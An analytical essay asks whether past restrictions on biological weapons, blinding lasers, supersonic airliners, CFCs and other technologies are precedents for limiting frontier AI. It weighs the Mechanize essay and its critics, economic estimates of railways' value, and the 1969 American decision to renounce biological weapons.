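# Do past technology restrictions tell us anything about restricting economically central technologies?

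## What does the objection claim?

Governments and firms sometimes restrict a technology that they know how to build. Here, "restriction" means any ban, cap, phase-out or regulation that stops or sharply reduces a technology's development or use. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to limit frontier AI, which means the most capable general AI systems at a given time and the training of their successors. They fear that such systems could escape human control or give a few people the means to do enormous harm. When critics reply that nobody can stop a technology, these advocates cite past restrictions as evidence that people have stopped several.

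Four cases come up again and again:

- Biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons.
- Blinding lasers. In 1995 a conference of states added a protocol to the UN convention on conventional weapons that bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet fielded them in large numbers.
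- Supersonic airliners. The US Congress stopped paying for an American model in 1971, and in 1973 American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land. The Anglo-French Concorde carried passengers until 2003, and nothing succeeded it.
- CFCs, the chlorofluorocarbon gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. They damage the ozone layer, and under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 governments agreed to cut production, and later to end it.

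The objection is that none of the technologies restricted in the past was very hard to give up. On this view, generals had better weapons than germs, airlines had ordinary jets, and refrigerator makers had other gases. Each restricted technology was a marginal good, meaning that losing it did little harm to the firms, states or members of the public who gained from it, because it was worth little or because a substitute was nearly as good. The objectors expect frontier AI to matter to almost every industry and every army. If so, people's willingness to give up Concorde is weak evidence about whether they would give up frontier AI.

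### General-purpose technologies

Part of the objection relies on the economic concept of a general purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) describes these as technologies that many sectors use, that keep improving for a long time, and that make invention more productive in the sectors that use them. For example, a better electric motor leads to new machine tools, which raise the demand for better motors. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) gives steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the Internet as examples, and links the feedback between such a technology and its applications to sustained economic growth.

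That feedback makes a general-purpose technology hard to give up. A refrigerator maker who loses a coolant needs one new coolant, but a country that gave up electricity would need a replacement in every workshop and kitchen. It would also lose inventions that nobody can yet predict.

A technology can be general-purpose without being irreplaceable. Steam engines were general-purpose, and electric motors and other engines replaced them. Nuclear weapons have a narrow use and no close substitute. An economically central technology, one on which a large share of output or growth depends, may or may not have a good replacement. People who raise the objection tend to conflate these three properties. The distinction matters because the loss from restricting a technology depends on how much worse the best alternative is.

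### The Mechanize essay

The fullest recent statement of the objection is Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's *The future of AI is already written* (2025). The three founded Mechanize, a company that automates work with AI, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there, so they have a commercial interest in readers accepting its conclusion.

Their immediate question is whether to build AI agents that replace workers outright or tools that assist them. They think this isn't a real choice, because somebody will build the agents anyway, and they argue for this in two stages.

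According to the first stage of the objection, technologies are invented soon after they become possible, regardless of who is around to invent them. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain separately built jet engines in the 1930s. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and professional armies after more than 10,000 years apart. By the essay's estimate, the computing power for a model like GPT-4 came within reach around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

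Simultaneous discovery is decent evidence against individual restraint, because if two people are about to invent the same process, it changes little when one of them holds back. But simultaneous discovery has no bearing on whether a law or treaty that binds both of them would hold.

In the second stage, which deals with restriction directly, Barnett and colleagues grant that the United States nearly ended nuclear power, but argue that this was easy because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams could replace it at nearly the same price. They argue that the true test is a technology with "unique, irreplaceable capabilities". Their main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built and kept despite international efforts to limit them. Their other examples are the Catholic monarchies' attempts to license and censor printing, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and the American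 attempt to control strong encryption in the 1990s.

These extra examples are weaker than they look because none shows a group of users agreeing to do without a technology, which a joint limit on frontier AI would require. In each, a government tried to keep a technology from other people, or to control how they used it, while the government or its own industry kept using it.

The essay also acknowledges human cloning as a counterexample but discounts it, arguing that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge. It therefore claims only that efforts to prevent a technology fail when the technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. In the essay's view, AI offers such advantages because a machine could in principle do any task, and a nation that refused AI would fall far behind.

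The essay makes a concession that readers of its title could easily miss. "Delaying or regulating its use may be possible," according to the essay, but forgoing such a technology entirely is beyond human capacity. The essay therefore does not rule out a cap on AI training that held for fifteen years, which would be a serious restriction by any ordinary standard.

### Older versions

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar reach a similar view by looking at a longer history. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later headed Microsoft AI. By "containment" he means the ability to monitor, curtail, control and perhaps close down a technology. He claims that almost every foundational technology, from pickaxes to planes, became cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely. He thinks moratoriums on AI and synthetic biology are unlikely because he cannot see states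 or companies unilaterally giving up something so valuable.

The word "unilaterally" leaves room for joint action, and the book later proposes ten steps toward containment, including treaties. The book's historical claim also has a sampling problem. People call a technology foundational only after it has spread, so the sample would exclude any technology that governments had suppressed in its first decade.

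The idea is older in arms control. Colin Gray, a British-born strategist, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that the more two nations want to fight, the less interest they have in accepting limits that matter. He concluded that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant". Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, traces the claim to Gray's reading of the interwar treaties and the American–Soviet nuclear talks. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies it to the present, arguing that the United States does not need a treaty with Britain or France and cannot get a worthwhile one from Russia or China. The most recent restatement is Dodge (2026), *Enduring Arms Control Myths*. In its foreword, Payne writes that hostile states will not give up power they believe to be critical to their goals. The last three works all come from the National Institute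 for Public Policy, an American research institute that Payne co-founded, so they amount to one school of thought and should not count as three independent sources.

Gray's thesis resembles the Mechanize argument, but Gray sees the obstacle as hostility between states, while Barnett and colleagues see it as the value of the technology. In Gray's view, two friendly states could scrap a very powerful weapon because neither needs it against the other, while two enemies may fail to agree even on a modest one. AI may well face both obstacles, given the rivalry between the United States and China, but the two claims need to be tested differently. A case in which friendly states gave up something valuable would count against the Mechanize rule but not against Gray's thesis.

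Gray's dilemma also leaves out much of arms control. Bauer, writing on conventional arms after the Cold War, replies that arms control arguably remains useful, and points out that it includes confidence-building, information exchange and verification as well as hard limits on weapons.

### The argument in steps

With the rhetoric removed, the objection looks like this:

1. The technologies that people gave up were marginal goods when they gave them up.
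2. People could give them up because they were marginal.
3. Frontier AI is not a marginal good.
4. So the precedents do not carry over to frontier AI.

The conclusion can be read as the weak claim that the precedents are poor evidence that anyone could restrict frontier AI, or as the strong claim that attempts to restrict it will fail. The premises support only the weak claim.

Let H be the hypothesis that societies can restrict a central technology once they think it dangerous enough, and let E be the record of the four cases. If marginal goods are easy to give up whether or not H is true, then P(E | H) and P(E | not-H) are about equal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of H then stays about the same after taking E into account.

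To get from there to a prediction of failure, the objector needs a further premise:

5. When a technology gives its users large advantages that nothing else can give them, attempts to restrict it fail.

Barnett and colleagues see this, which is why they bring in nuclear weapons. The four standard cases cannot support premise 5, since by the objector's own account none of them involved an economically central technology. The premise needs separate evidence that people have tried to restrict such technologies and failed. It also needs a time scale. Given its concession about delay, the essay defends the claim that nobody will forgo such a technology permanently, and a campaigner who wants a ten-year pause for safety research could accept that claim without changing position.

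### Two replies

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, challenged the underlying intuition three years before the Mechanize essay. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value and that people have slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, gene drives, geoengineering, human cloning and a good deal of medical research. One of her examples is strep A vaccines. American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year.

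The values in Grace's list are her own guesses. Some entries, such as nuclear energy and fracking, had obvious substitutes, so an objector can group them with CFCs. She says of the weapons on her list that "maybe these just aren't useful". Medical research is the hardest entry for an objector to explain, because a patient without a vaccine often has nothing nearly as good, and drug companies have strong financial reasons to hurry. But regulators mostly delay medical products rather than end them. Delay is enough for Grace's argument, since she defends only slowing AI. She criticizes the habit of treating any delay short of forever as if it were no delay.

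Her other argument concerns the incentive to build. In a simple example, two players each choose whether to build a weapon. Building uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten from the other. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does. The incentives change if there is also a 50% chance that building by either or both players destroys everything, in which case each player loses ten units. A lone builder now loses one unit on average, so a player does better to abstain if the other abstains. If the other builds, a player loses ten units on average by abstaining and six by building, so building is better. Each player wants to do what the other does, and mutual restraint becomes stable.

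On these payoffs, the temptation to build alone disappears once the chance of destruction passes 45%. That is far above the median estimate Grace reports from machine-learning researchers, who put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5–10%. But the threshold is very sensitive to the stakes, and falls to about 8% if each player loses a hundred units from destruction. Grace calls her own numbers made up, so they should not be read as a forecast. Still, the example shows that a large prize cannot by itself establish premise 5, because what people do also depends on how dangerous they think building is and what they expect their rivals to do.

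Luke Drago replied to the Mechanize essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He too has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI systems meant to serve individual users. Drago observes that the essay starts with the sweeping claim that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place, then retreats to a narrower one about decisive advantages. He charges that the narrower claim is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can call any technology decisive if people developed it and not decisive if they didn't.

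The charge is fair if the only evidence of a technology's value is what happened to it, but not if someone estimates the value independently, ideally from documents written before the decision.

Drago's main historical example is renewable energy. For a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute. Governments and investors put money into solar and wind power before either could compete, and both now compete on cost. This amends the objection, because it means that deliberate effort can move a good from central in one decade to closer to marginal in the next. It also partly concedes the objection, since Drago wants to steer AI toward systems that assist people and does not argue for a ban. His example fits the rule that restriction gets easier once a substitute exists, and adds that people can create the substitute.

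He is less convincing when he argues that a company that needs to recruit cannot believe its goal is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues hold that people can speed up full automation but not prevent it, and a company could believe this and still recruit.

### What would count against each premise

The claim that the restricted goods were marginal would fail if records from the time showed that beneficiaries expected a heavy loss. Such records include order books, military assessments and industry estimates of what substitutes would cost. Later records can be misleading because firms invest in replacements after a ban and the replacements get cheaper, which makes almost anything people gave up long ago look marginal in hindsight.

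The objection claims that the technologies were restricted because they had low value. The four cases alone cannot establish this causal claim, because they include no failed restrictions for comparison. Many nearly worthless products have never been banned, so low value is at most part of the explanation. It would be evidence against the claim if another feature, such as visible harm, a small number of producers or easy inspection, predicted success better than low value did. Cases in which people gave up valuable goods would be more direct evidence against it.

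For frontier AI, the relevant loss is only part of the value of AI as a whole, because a limit on training more capable models would leave existing models in use as the obvious substitute. Premise 3 would be doubtful if existing or more specialised systems could deliver most of what people want from their successors, or if the developers themselves came to expect more harm than gain from the next generation. Forecasts that successors will transform growth or warfare support the premise to the extent that those forecasts are reliable.

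Premise 5 is the most vulnerable. A single clear case in which people gave up a central technology before they had a good replacement would refute it as a law, but not as a tendency. Testing it as a tendency requires counting both successful and failed attempts, including failed campaigns that left little trace. The possible counterexamples are the slave trade (an economic institution, if not a technology in the usual sense), the battleship limits of the 1920s, and the nuclear arms treaties, all of which are well outside the standard four cases.

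## What does a restriction cost those who benefit?

Two of the objection's premises depend on how much people lose when they give up a technology. "Marginal" describes that loss poorly because it can mean several things. The technology may be worth little, or it may have a close substitute. It may be valuable to society but bring almost no benefit to the firm or government that decides whether to keep it. Or it may matter mostly because a rival has it. A technology can be marginal in one of these senses and still be a large loss in another.

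### Social saving

Suppose a technology is worth 100 a year to a country, after costs, and its best substitute would be worth 95. Losing the technology would cost the country 5 a year. Another technology is worth only 20 a year, but its best substitute would be worth 5, so losing it would cost 15 a year. The country would lose three times as much by giving up the less valuable technology.

Economic historians measure this kind of loss as a social saving. Leunig (2010), in *Social Savings*, defines it as the extra amount that a society would have to pay to do without an innovation what it now does with it:

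social saving = (unit cost with the substitute − unit cost with the technology) × quantity used

If a million people pay $8 for something that would otherwise cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

The formula assumes that people would buy the same quantity at the higher price. In practice they would buy less, and someone who skips a journey they hardly wanted loses less than the extra fare. So the social saving usually overstates what buyers would lose, especially when the technology has cut prices sharply. In 1865, rail travel in England and Wales cost at most an eighth as much as stagecoach travel. Leunig calculates from another historian's figures that the social saving was about 4.5 times passengers' real gain.

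### American railways in 1890

Robert Fogel, an American economic historian, devised the measure in the early 1960s, when most historians assumed that railways had been indispensable to American growth. Fogel pointed out that a technology can be used everywhere and still be worth little. If trains had been very slightly cheaper than canal boats and identical in every other way, they would have taken all the traffic but saved the country almost nothing.

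To measure how much American railways saved, Fogel estimated what it would have cost to ship the farm produce they carried in 1890 between the same places without trains. The answer depended heavily on the substitute. If wagons had been the only alternative, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income. With canals available, the saving on farm trade between regions was about 1%. Fogel also used detailed maps to lay out 37 canals, totalling 5,000 miles, that would have been worth digging in a country without railways. When he extended his results to all freight, he put the saving at no more than 4.7% of gross national product.

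That figure leaves out the benefits to passengers, which can be large. Leunig estimates in *Time is Money* that the time passengers saved on British railways was worth over 10% of national income by 1912, and that cheaper fares bring the total to about 14%. Even for the United States in 1890, Albert Fishlow, who studied the same question as Fogel, estimated roughly double Fogel's figure.

The substitute also explains much of the variation between countries. Railways saved roughly 20–40% of national income around 1910 in Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, according to the studies that Leunig collects. He warns against close comparison because the studies rest on different assumptions, and a very low estimate for China in 1933 (0.5%) may only mean that China had built few railways. But it makes sense that a country with few canals would find trains much harder to give up.

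Later economists revisited Fogel's question with a different method. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, calculated how cheaply each American county could trade with the others, which they call its market access, and used this to estimate how much value farmland would have lost without railways. They estimated an annual loss of 3.2% of national product. This is close to Fogel's result, which they and their successors put at 2.7%, well under his 4.7% ceiling.

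Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, got much larger estimates by looking at factories. The average county's factories spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of revenue, according to census returns. Hornbeck and Rotemberg infer that obstacles such as scarce credit and high markups kept factories too small, so that an extra dollar spent on production yielded more than a dollar's worth of goods. Cheap transport encouraged the factories to expand, and the country gained the difference. Fogel's method misses this gain because it counts only savings on transport, and Donaldson and Hornbeck's misses it because the gain doesn't show up in land prices.

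The size of the gain from railways depends on what would have happened to the population without them. If the population had stayed the same, Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that American productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower. Adding Fogel's 2.7% for more expensive transport gives a loss of about 8%. If instead enough people had left or never come to bring wages back to their actual level, productivity would have been 26.7% lower.

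The two scenarios spread the loss differently. In the 26.7% case, only about a third of the workers remain, and they are by assumption as well off as before. In the 5.5% case, everybody stays, people crowd into the areas near waterways, and workers' living standards fall by a third. The 5.5% case is therefore worse for an ordinary worker, although a government that measures its power by the size of its economy would fear the 26.7% case more.

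Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the truth lies somewhere between these extremes. For their larger figures, they also assume that farms were held back as much as factories. If only factories were held back, the 26.7% falls to 16.5%, and if nothing was held back, the extra loss disappears.

Estimates of what the United States would have lost without its railways range from about 3% of output to about 27%. Railways were clearly central to the economy, but whether they were indispensable is unsettled, and most of the disagreement is about the rest of the economy rather than about trains. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's result supports the objector in one respect. If a technology that many industries use also helps them overcome inefficiencies, the price of the nearest substitute will understate the economic harm of losing it. By their estimate, Fogel's extra canals would have made up only 12% of the loss.

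Few restrictions abolish a technology, though, and milder measures lower productivity much less in the same model. Productivity in 1890 would have been 2.6% lower if the railway network had stopped growing in 1880, and 9.9% lower if it had stopped in 1870. Doubling every railway's rates would have lowered it by 8.7%. The loss from a freeze on expansion would thus have been fairly small after ten years but much larger after twenty, as the missing growth accumulated. A limit on training new AI models would resemble such a freeze more than an abolition.

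### Who gets the value

The social saving measures the loss to a whole society, but firms and governments respond to their own losses. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that American railways in 1890 produced a social return of 48% a year on the capital invested in them, and that the railway companies collected only 7% of that return. Most of the loss from a restriction would therefore have fallen on farmers, manufacturers and workers, and the companies would have had much less reason to fight it than one would infer from the national figures.

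Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, ran into this problem when it looked for people who had held back from a tempting technology. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa draws on research by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger to compare geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. Geoengineering here means releasing particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a trial vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease, which can save months of waiting for people to catch it naturally.

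| Technology | Estimated value to society | What an interested actor could capture |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | Trillions of dollars and at least hundreds of thousands of lives | Billions of dollars in extra profit for Pfizer or Moderna |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Unclear, since much of the gain is better public health |

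The values for nuclear power come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list of cases the group has studied or might study.

In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger considers who might pay for geoengineering, which he expects to cost $1–10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. An oil company would gain only marginally and might lose customers in a backlash. A large country's net gain would be on the order of $10 billion a year, between a thousandth and a hundredth of the estimated benefit to the world.

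Some of that gap probably comes from the method. Heninger bases the world figure on the damage climate change would do by mid-century, but the national figure on what large countries now spend on climate policy and the gains they expect from it. A country with a tenth of the world economy might expect closer to a tenth of the world's benefit, or at least $100 billion a year. So a large country may have given up much more than Heninger estimates, although its government may never have thought of the choice that way.

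Korzekwa isn't sure whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and he calls the difficulty of knowing who could capture the value "the biggest reason for doubt" about these cases. If nobody could capture much of it, little restraint was needed. He also expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture that of nuclear power or geoengineering, so these cases may make restraint look easier than it would be for AI.

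The vaccine case is stronger because a few identifiable companies stood to gain. In AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023), Heninger estimates that Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by releasing a vaccine two months earlier. But American researchers need approval from institutional review boards, the ethics committees that oversee medical research, and these boards have little to gain by giving it. A board rarely shares the credit when a trial leads to a discovery, and can expect infamy if it approves a trial that people come to see as unethical.

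### Rivals and harm to oneself

A beneficiary can also lose ground to rivals who don't accept the same restriction. This loss can be large even when the technology doesn't benefit the world as a whole. Grace's two players can each spend one unit on a weapon that takes ten from an unarmed rival. Ignoring the chance of destruction, if both build it, each ends up one unit worse off than if neither had. A player who then gives up the weapon alone falls from minus one to minus ten, a loss of nine. If both give it up together, each gains one.

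How much a party loses from a restriction depends heavily on whether it binds everyone, because some of a technology's apparent value is only an advantage over somebody else. An effective joint restriction removes that advantage along with the fear of falling behind, but the parties still lose the technology's other benefits. Two countries that both gave up railways would keep their relative position but have worse transport.

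A technology can also harm the people who profit from it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects only cases in which the harm would not directly affect the actor who held back. This makes sense for a study of restraint, because avoiding harm to yourself takes no special virtue. But this criterion excludes much of what matters for AI. Many people who want limits on frontier AI believe that an AI system beyond human control would also harm the firm and the country that built it. If developers came to share that belief, they could support a limit out of self-interest.

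How much of this harm a beneficiary can avoid also depends on what others do. A country that closes a dangerous factory protects the people who live near it, whatever its neighbours do. But if the danger is global and any developer could cause it, a country that stops alone removes only its own contribution to the danger.

### A test for accepting a restriction

These quantities can go into one inequality. A beneficiary gains by accepting a restriction if

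D > k(V − S) + R

where:

- V is the value of the technology to society over the period of the restriction, after costs.
- S is the value of the best substitute over the same period.
- k is the share of the difference that this beneficiary would lose.
- R is what the beneficiary would lose, on top of that, to rivals who carry on.
- D is the expected harm to this beneficiary that the restriction would prevent.

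Replacing the technology worth 100 with its substitute worth 95 means a loss of 5, so a firm that bears 40% of the loss loses 2. If every competitor faces the same restriction, R is zero and the firm gains by accepting if D is greater than 2. If competitors are not restricted and would take 10 from the firm, D has to be greater than 12. For the technology worth 20 with a substitute worth 5, D has to be greater than 6 under a joint restriction. That technology is worth only a fifth as much, but replacing it means a loss of 15.

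When a danger is global, joint action raises D, because the restriction prevents harm from everyone's use of the technology, and lowers R. A government could therefore sensibly refuse to stop alone but agree to stop with its rivals, without changing its view of the technology's value or danger.

In these terms, the objection is that the right-hand side was small in every successful precedent and will be very large for frontier AI. A historical case can answer the objection only if its right-hand side was also large. A large V isn't enough, because electricity from nuclear power was worth a lot but coal could supply most of it.

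The inequality only describes when a beneficiary would choose a restriction. Governments also impose restrictions on beneficiaries who would rather not have them, as the review boards in effect did to the vaccine companies. Such cases are stronger evidence against the objection than voluntary ones, provided the beneficiary was powerful and stood to lose a lot. When a firm accepts a restriction that leaves it better off, we learn little about whether anyone could impose one that leaves it much worse off.

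D is the hardest term to estimate. Historians can find prices for canals and coal, but people who supported a restriction often disagreed about how bad the danger was, and many objected to a technology because of what it did to other people. Such an ethical objection counts toward D only if the beneficiary cares about those people or fears losing customers or staff over it. So if a beneficiary gave up something valuable for ethical reasons, the inequality will make the decision look irrational, and a historian who assumes that people act rationally may wrongly conclude that the technology wasn't worth much.

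### When to do the valuation

A restriction changes the quantities in the inequality. S rises as substitutes improve, while V stalls because people stop improving the restricted technology. Korzekwa thinks this happened to nuclear power. At first, the cost of building nuclear capacity fell by a steady fraction each time the world's total doubled. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Nuclear plants are now too expensive to compete in many places, so someone looking only at current prices could conclude that countries lost little by giving them up.

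Technologies that lose out in the market also stop improving. As Leunig points out, Fogel had to estimate what canals could have done in 1890 using evidence from long after people had stopped trying to improve them. If Americans had kept working on canals, boats and locks might have become cheaper, and railways would look easier to replace.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, thinks hindsight makes people too pessimistic about restraint in general. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, he argues that people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and mostly forget the proposals that nobody built. When people do come across an abandoned project, they tend to assume that "the technology probably was never viable, and they recognized it". They then don't count it as evidence of restraint, so restraint looks rarer than it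 was.

Maas lists many candidates, including 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, most of which they abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon meant to spread radioactive material, and the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned was never built. People in England went centuries without building mechanical sawmills because many wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The sawmill case supports Maas's point well, since the sawmills would have worked and people avoided them for a reason unrelated to their value.

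The rest of the list needs more care, because most entries get only a line or two, with no estimate of what anyone gave up. Maas concedes that in some cases decision-makers seem to have thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. One of his examples is Project Westford, in which the United States put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. Communications satellites soon did the job better, so the United States gave up very little by abandoning the needles.

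An advocate of restraint who counts Westford as a sacrifice is overrating a technology that would have failed anyway, which is the opposite of the mistake Maas describes. This is easy to do because a cancelled project leaves behind the forecasts of people who wanted to build it and had every reason to promise a lot. Nobody finds out what it would have cost or whether customers would have bought it. Someone looking for examples of heroic restraint will also tend to choose the projects with the most impressive promises.

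The estimated savings from challenge trials grow quickly under bolder assumptions. Heninger estimates that ending the pandemic two months earlier would have saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion. If researchers had skipped the preparations and exposed volunteers directly to people who were already ill, he estimates that they would have identified working vaccines six months earlier and saved $2.4–5.3 trillion. He calls this second estimate very speculative because he could find no detailed plan for such a trial, factories might not have been ready to make the vaccine any sooner, and a rushed vaccine might have put people off. If any of those problems had proved serious, the ethics rules would have cost much less than $2.4–5.3 trillion.

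Using only what people knew at the time avoids some of these errors but can make V too low, because early versions of a technology are often not worth much. Leunig reports one estimate that steam engines contributed only about 0.2% of British national income in 1800. A ban that year would have seemed to cost almost nothing, but by 1850 it would surely have cost far more. So V should include what beneficiaries expected from later versions, discounted for the chance that those versions would disappoint.

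The best way to check for both kinds of error is to look at a place that didn't adopt the restriction. If people there kept using the technology and paying for it themselves, it was probably worth something to those who gave it up elsewhere. If they were free to use it but stopped anyway, people under the restriction probably lost little. Italy banned nuclear power while France kept building plants, so the two countries can be compared. For a technology that every country gave up, historians can only rely on what its beneficiaries said and spent before the decision.

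## Were bioweapons and blinding lasers marginal?

Historians can read what American officials thought they were giving up when they renounced biological weapons, because the government has declassified many of the papers. The record on blinding lasers is thinner, partly because armies had hardly begun to use them.

### The American review of 1969

*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) says that the United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. The American programme had a laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and an open-air testing site at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah.

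In April 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for the review that ended the US biological weapons programme, hoping to get ahead of bad publicity. The Vietnam War had already fed public criticism of the programme, and he expected more. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, commissioned the review in May. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) traces the response to Laird's request through declassified papers.

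The National Security Council staff summarised the findings for a meeting on 30 October. They wrote that biological weapons were cheap and that a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but that nobody could reliably predict or confine the effects. Retaliating in kind would achieve little, because it would take time to detect an attack, strike back and infect the enemy's population. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably make germs redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They saw a possible use for germs that only incapacitate people, but mainly in a first strike on an unprepared enemy that couldn't escalate.

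Almost every agency agreed. Laird's office recommended keeping only defensive research, and only the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were likely to dissent. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president saying that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons if anyone used germs against it.

Nixon announced the renunciation on 25 November. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) told officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and refer instead to a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme. The research was to be defensive, though Wampler notes that the order still allowed any offensive work needed for defence.

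The same review covered chemical weapons and tear gas. Nerve gas acts fast enough to matter on a battlefield, and the staff recorded a serious argument that the United States needed it to answer a Soviet gas attack in Europe. Nixon renounced its first use but kept a stockpile for retaliation. American troops were already using tear gas in Vietnam, where the staff thought it had reduced American casualties, and Nixon let them continue. All of these weapons drew criticism abroad or at home. As the objection would predict, Nixon went furthest in giving up biological weapons, which his officials thought were the least useful.

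### What the trials had shown

The Army's trials suggested that biological weapons might work rather well, even if they had "no clearly defined military utility". In the Shady Grove tests of the mid-1960s, an attack jet released clouds of infectious bacteria over the Pacific at night, upwind of caged monkeys on five tugboats. The largest cloud was 32 miles long and travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history *The Biology of Doom*. In autumn 1968 another jet spread a bacterial toxin over part of Eniwetok Atoll and a grid stretching 40–50 kilometres downwind. The Department of Defense's *DTC Test 68-50* (2002) gives the purpose as estimating how many casualties such a weapon would cause, and over what area.

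In *nixon decision of 1969*, an email exchange with the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, the journalist David Hoffman (2010) described several thousand pages of test documents he had been allowed to read. According to the documents, the Army had spread live agents over as much as 7,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Delaware. It had also freeze-dried the bacterium that causes tularemia, a debilitating and sometimes fatal fever, and recorded no decay in the air.

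These claims deserve some suspicion. Hoffman thought that their author had been involved with the programme and probably wanted the tests to look successful. He also found a memo about the tables that the programme had used since 1957 to predict casualties. Twelve of the 30 tables were wrong, some by a factor of ten. Meselson had heard second-hand that a Chemical Corps general considered the reports inaccurate and the tests unsatisfactory.

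Nixon's scientific advisers apparently knew the results anyway. Richard Garwin, a physicist on the President's Science Advisory Committee, told Hoffman that the committee had access to all the results and had reviewed them. The committee still recommended renouncing offensive biological warfare and destroying the stocks. Michael Guhin, who assembled the decision papers for Kissinger, thought that Nixon might have received a summary of the tests but had based his decision on larger considerations. Meselson doubted that Nixon would have paid much attention to the tests.

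Even if the most optimistic reports about bioweapons were right, it isn't obvious that the United States lost much by giving them up. If one aircraft could infect most of a large city, the victims would still not fall ill until days later, and the United States could already destroy any Soviet city with nuclear weapons within an hour or so.

Some people who had worked on bioweapons disagreed. Wampler cites J.H. Rothschild, a retired general who had worked on the programme and claimed in 1964 that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop a conventional attack on Western Europe. Brucellosis rarely kills, so this would have been an option short of nuclear war, which nuclear weapons could not have replaced. Nixon's officials didn't find such ideas convincing, but the testers were still interested in 1969. *Cancellation Analysis* records that they planned a trial to measure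 how sunlight affects airborne germs, and that they listed it as deferred after Nixon's announcement.

### Cheap weapons and toxins

American officials also wanted biological weapons gone because other countries might acquire them, a concern that had little to do with whether the weapons worked. The Council's staff thought that virtually any industrial nation could make them. A policy paper from the Johnson years, published by the State Department, starts from the hypothesis that the spread of lethal chemical and biological weapons to new states was against the national interest, and aims to avoid American actions that might encourage it.

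The United States was far ahead in expensive weapons such as bombers and missiles, and a cheap means of mass killing would have helped poorer countries catch up. A state in that position can gain from a ban on an effective weapon if the ban keeps others from getting it. This helps explain why Nixon publicly renounced biological weapons and backed a British proposal for a worldwide treaty, when he could have let the programme run down quietly. He also wanted the credit. According to a message Wampler quotes, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could never have achieved it.

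Toxins are a slightly harder case for the objection, because the military asked to keep something and was refused. A toxin is a poison produced by a living thing, and after Nixon's announcement officials argued over whether toxins counted as chemical or biological weapons. The Joint Chiefs thought one toxin, staphylococcal enterotoxin, was worth further research, according to a memo by Guhin that Wampler summarises. It was the agent used in the Eniwetok trial, and it can incapacitate soldiers for a week or two. Hoffman found that the Army had been testing it together with tularemia to make the illness worse and longer.

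Meselson recalled that Laird wanted to keep toxins if chemists could make them without bacteria, and that the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them either way. In *What Policy for Toxins?*, a paper he sent to Kissinger, Meselson (1970) recommended treating toxins as biological weapons. He wrote in the covering letter that "we would lose nothing of important value". Nixon renounced toxins in February 1970. He overruled the military, but it didn't lose much, because the stock of enterotoxin was a few hundred pounds and a military mask protects against it.

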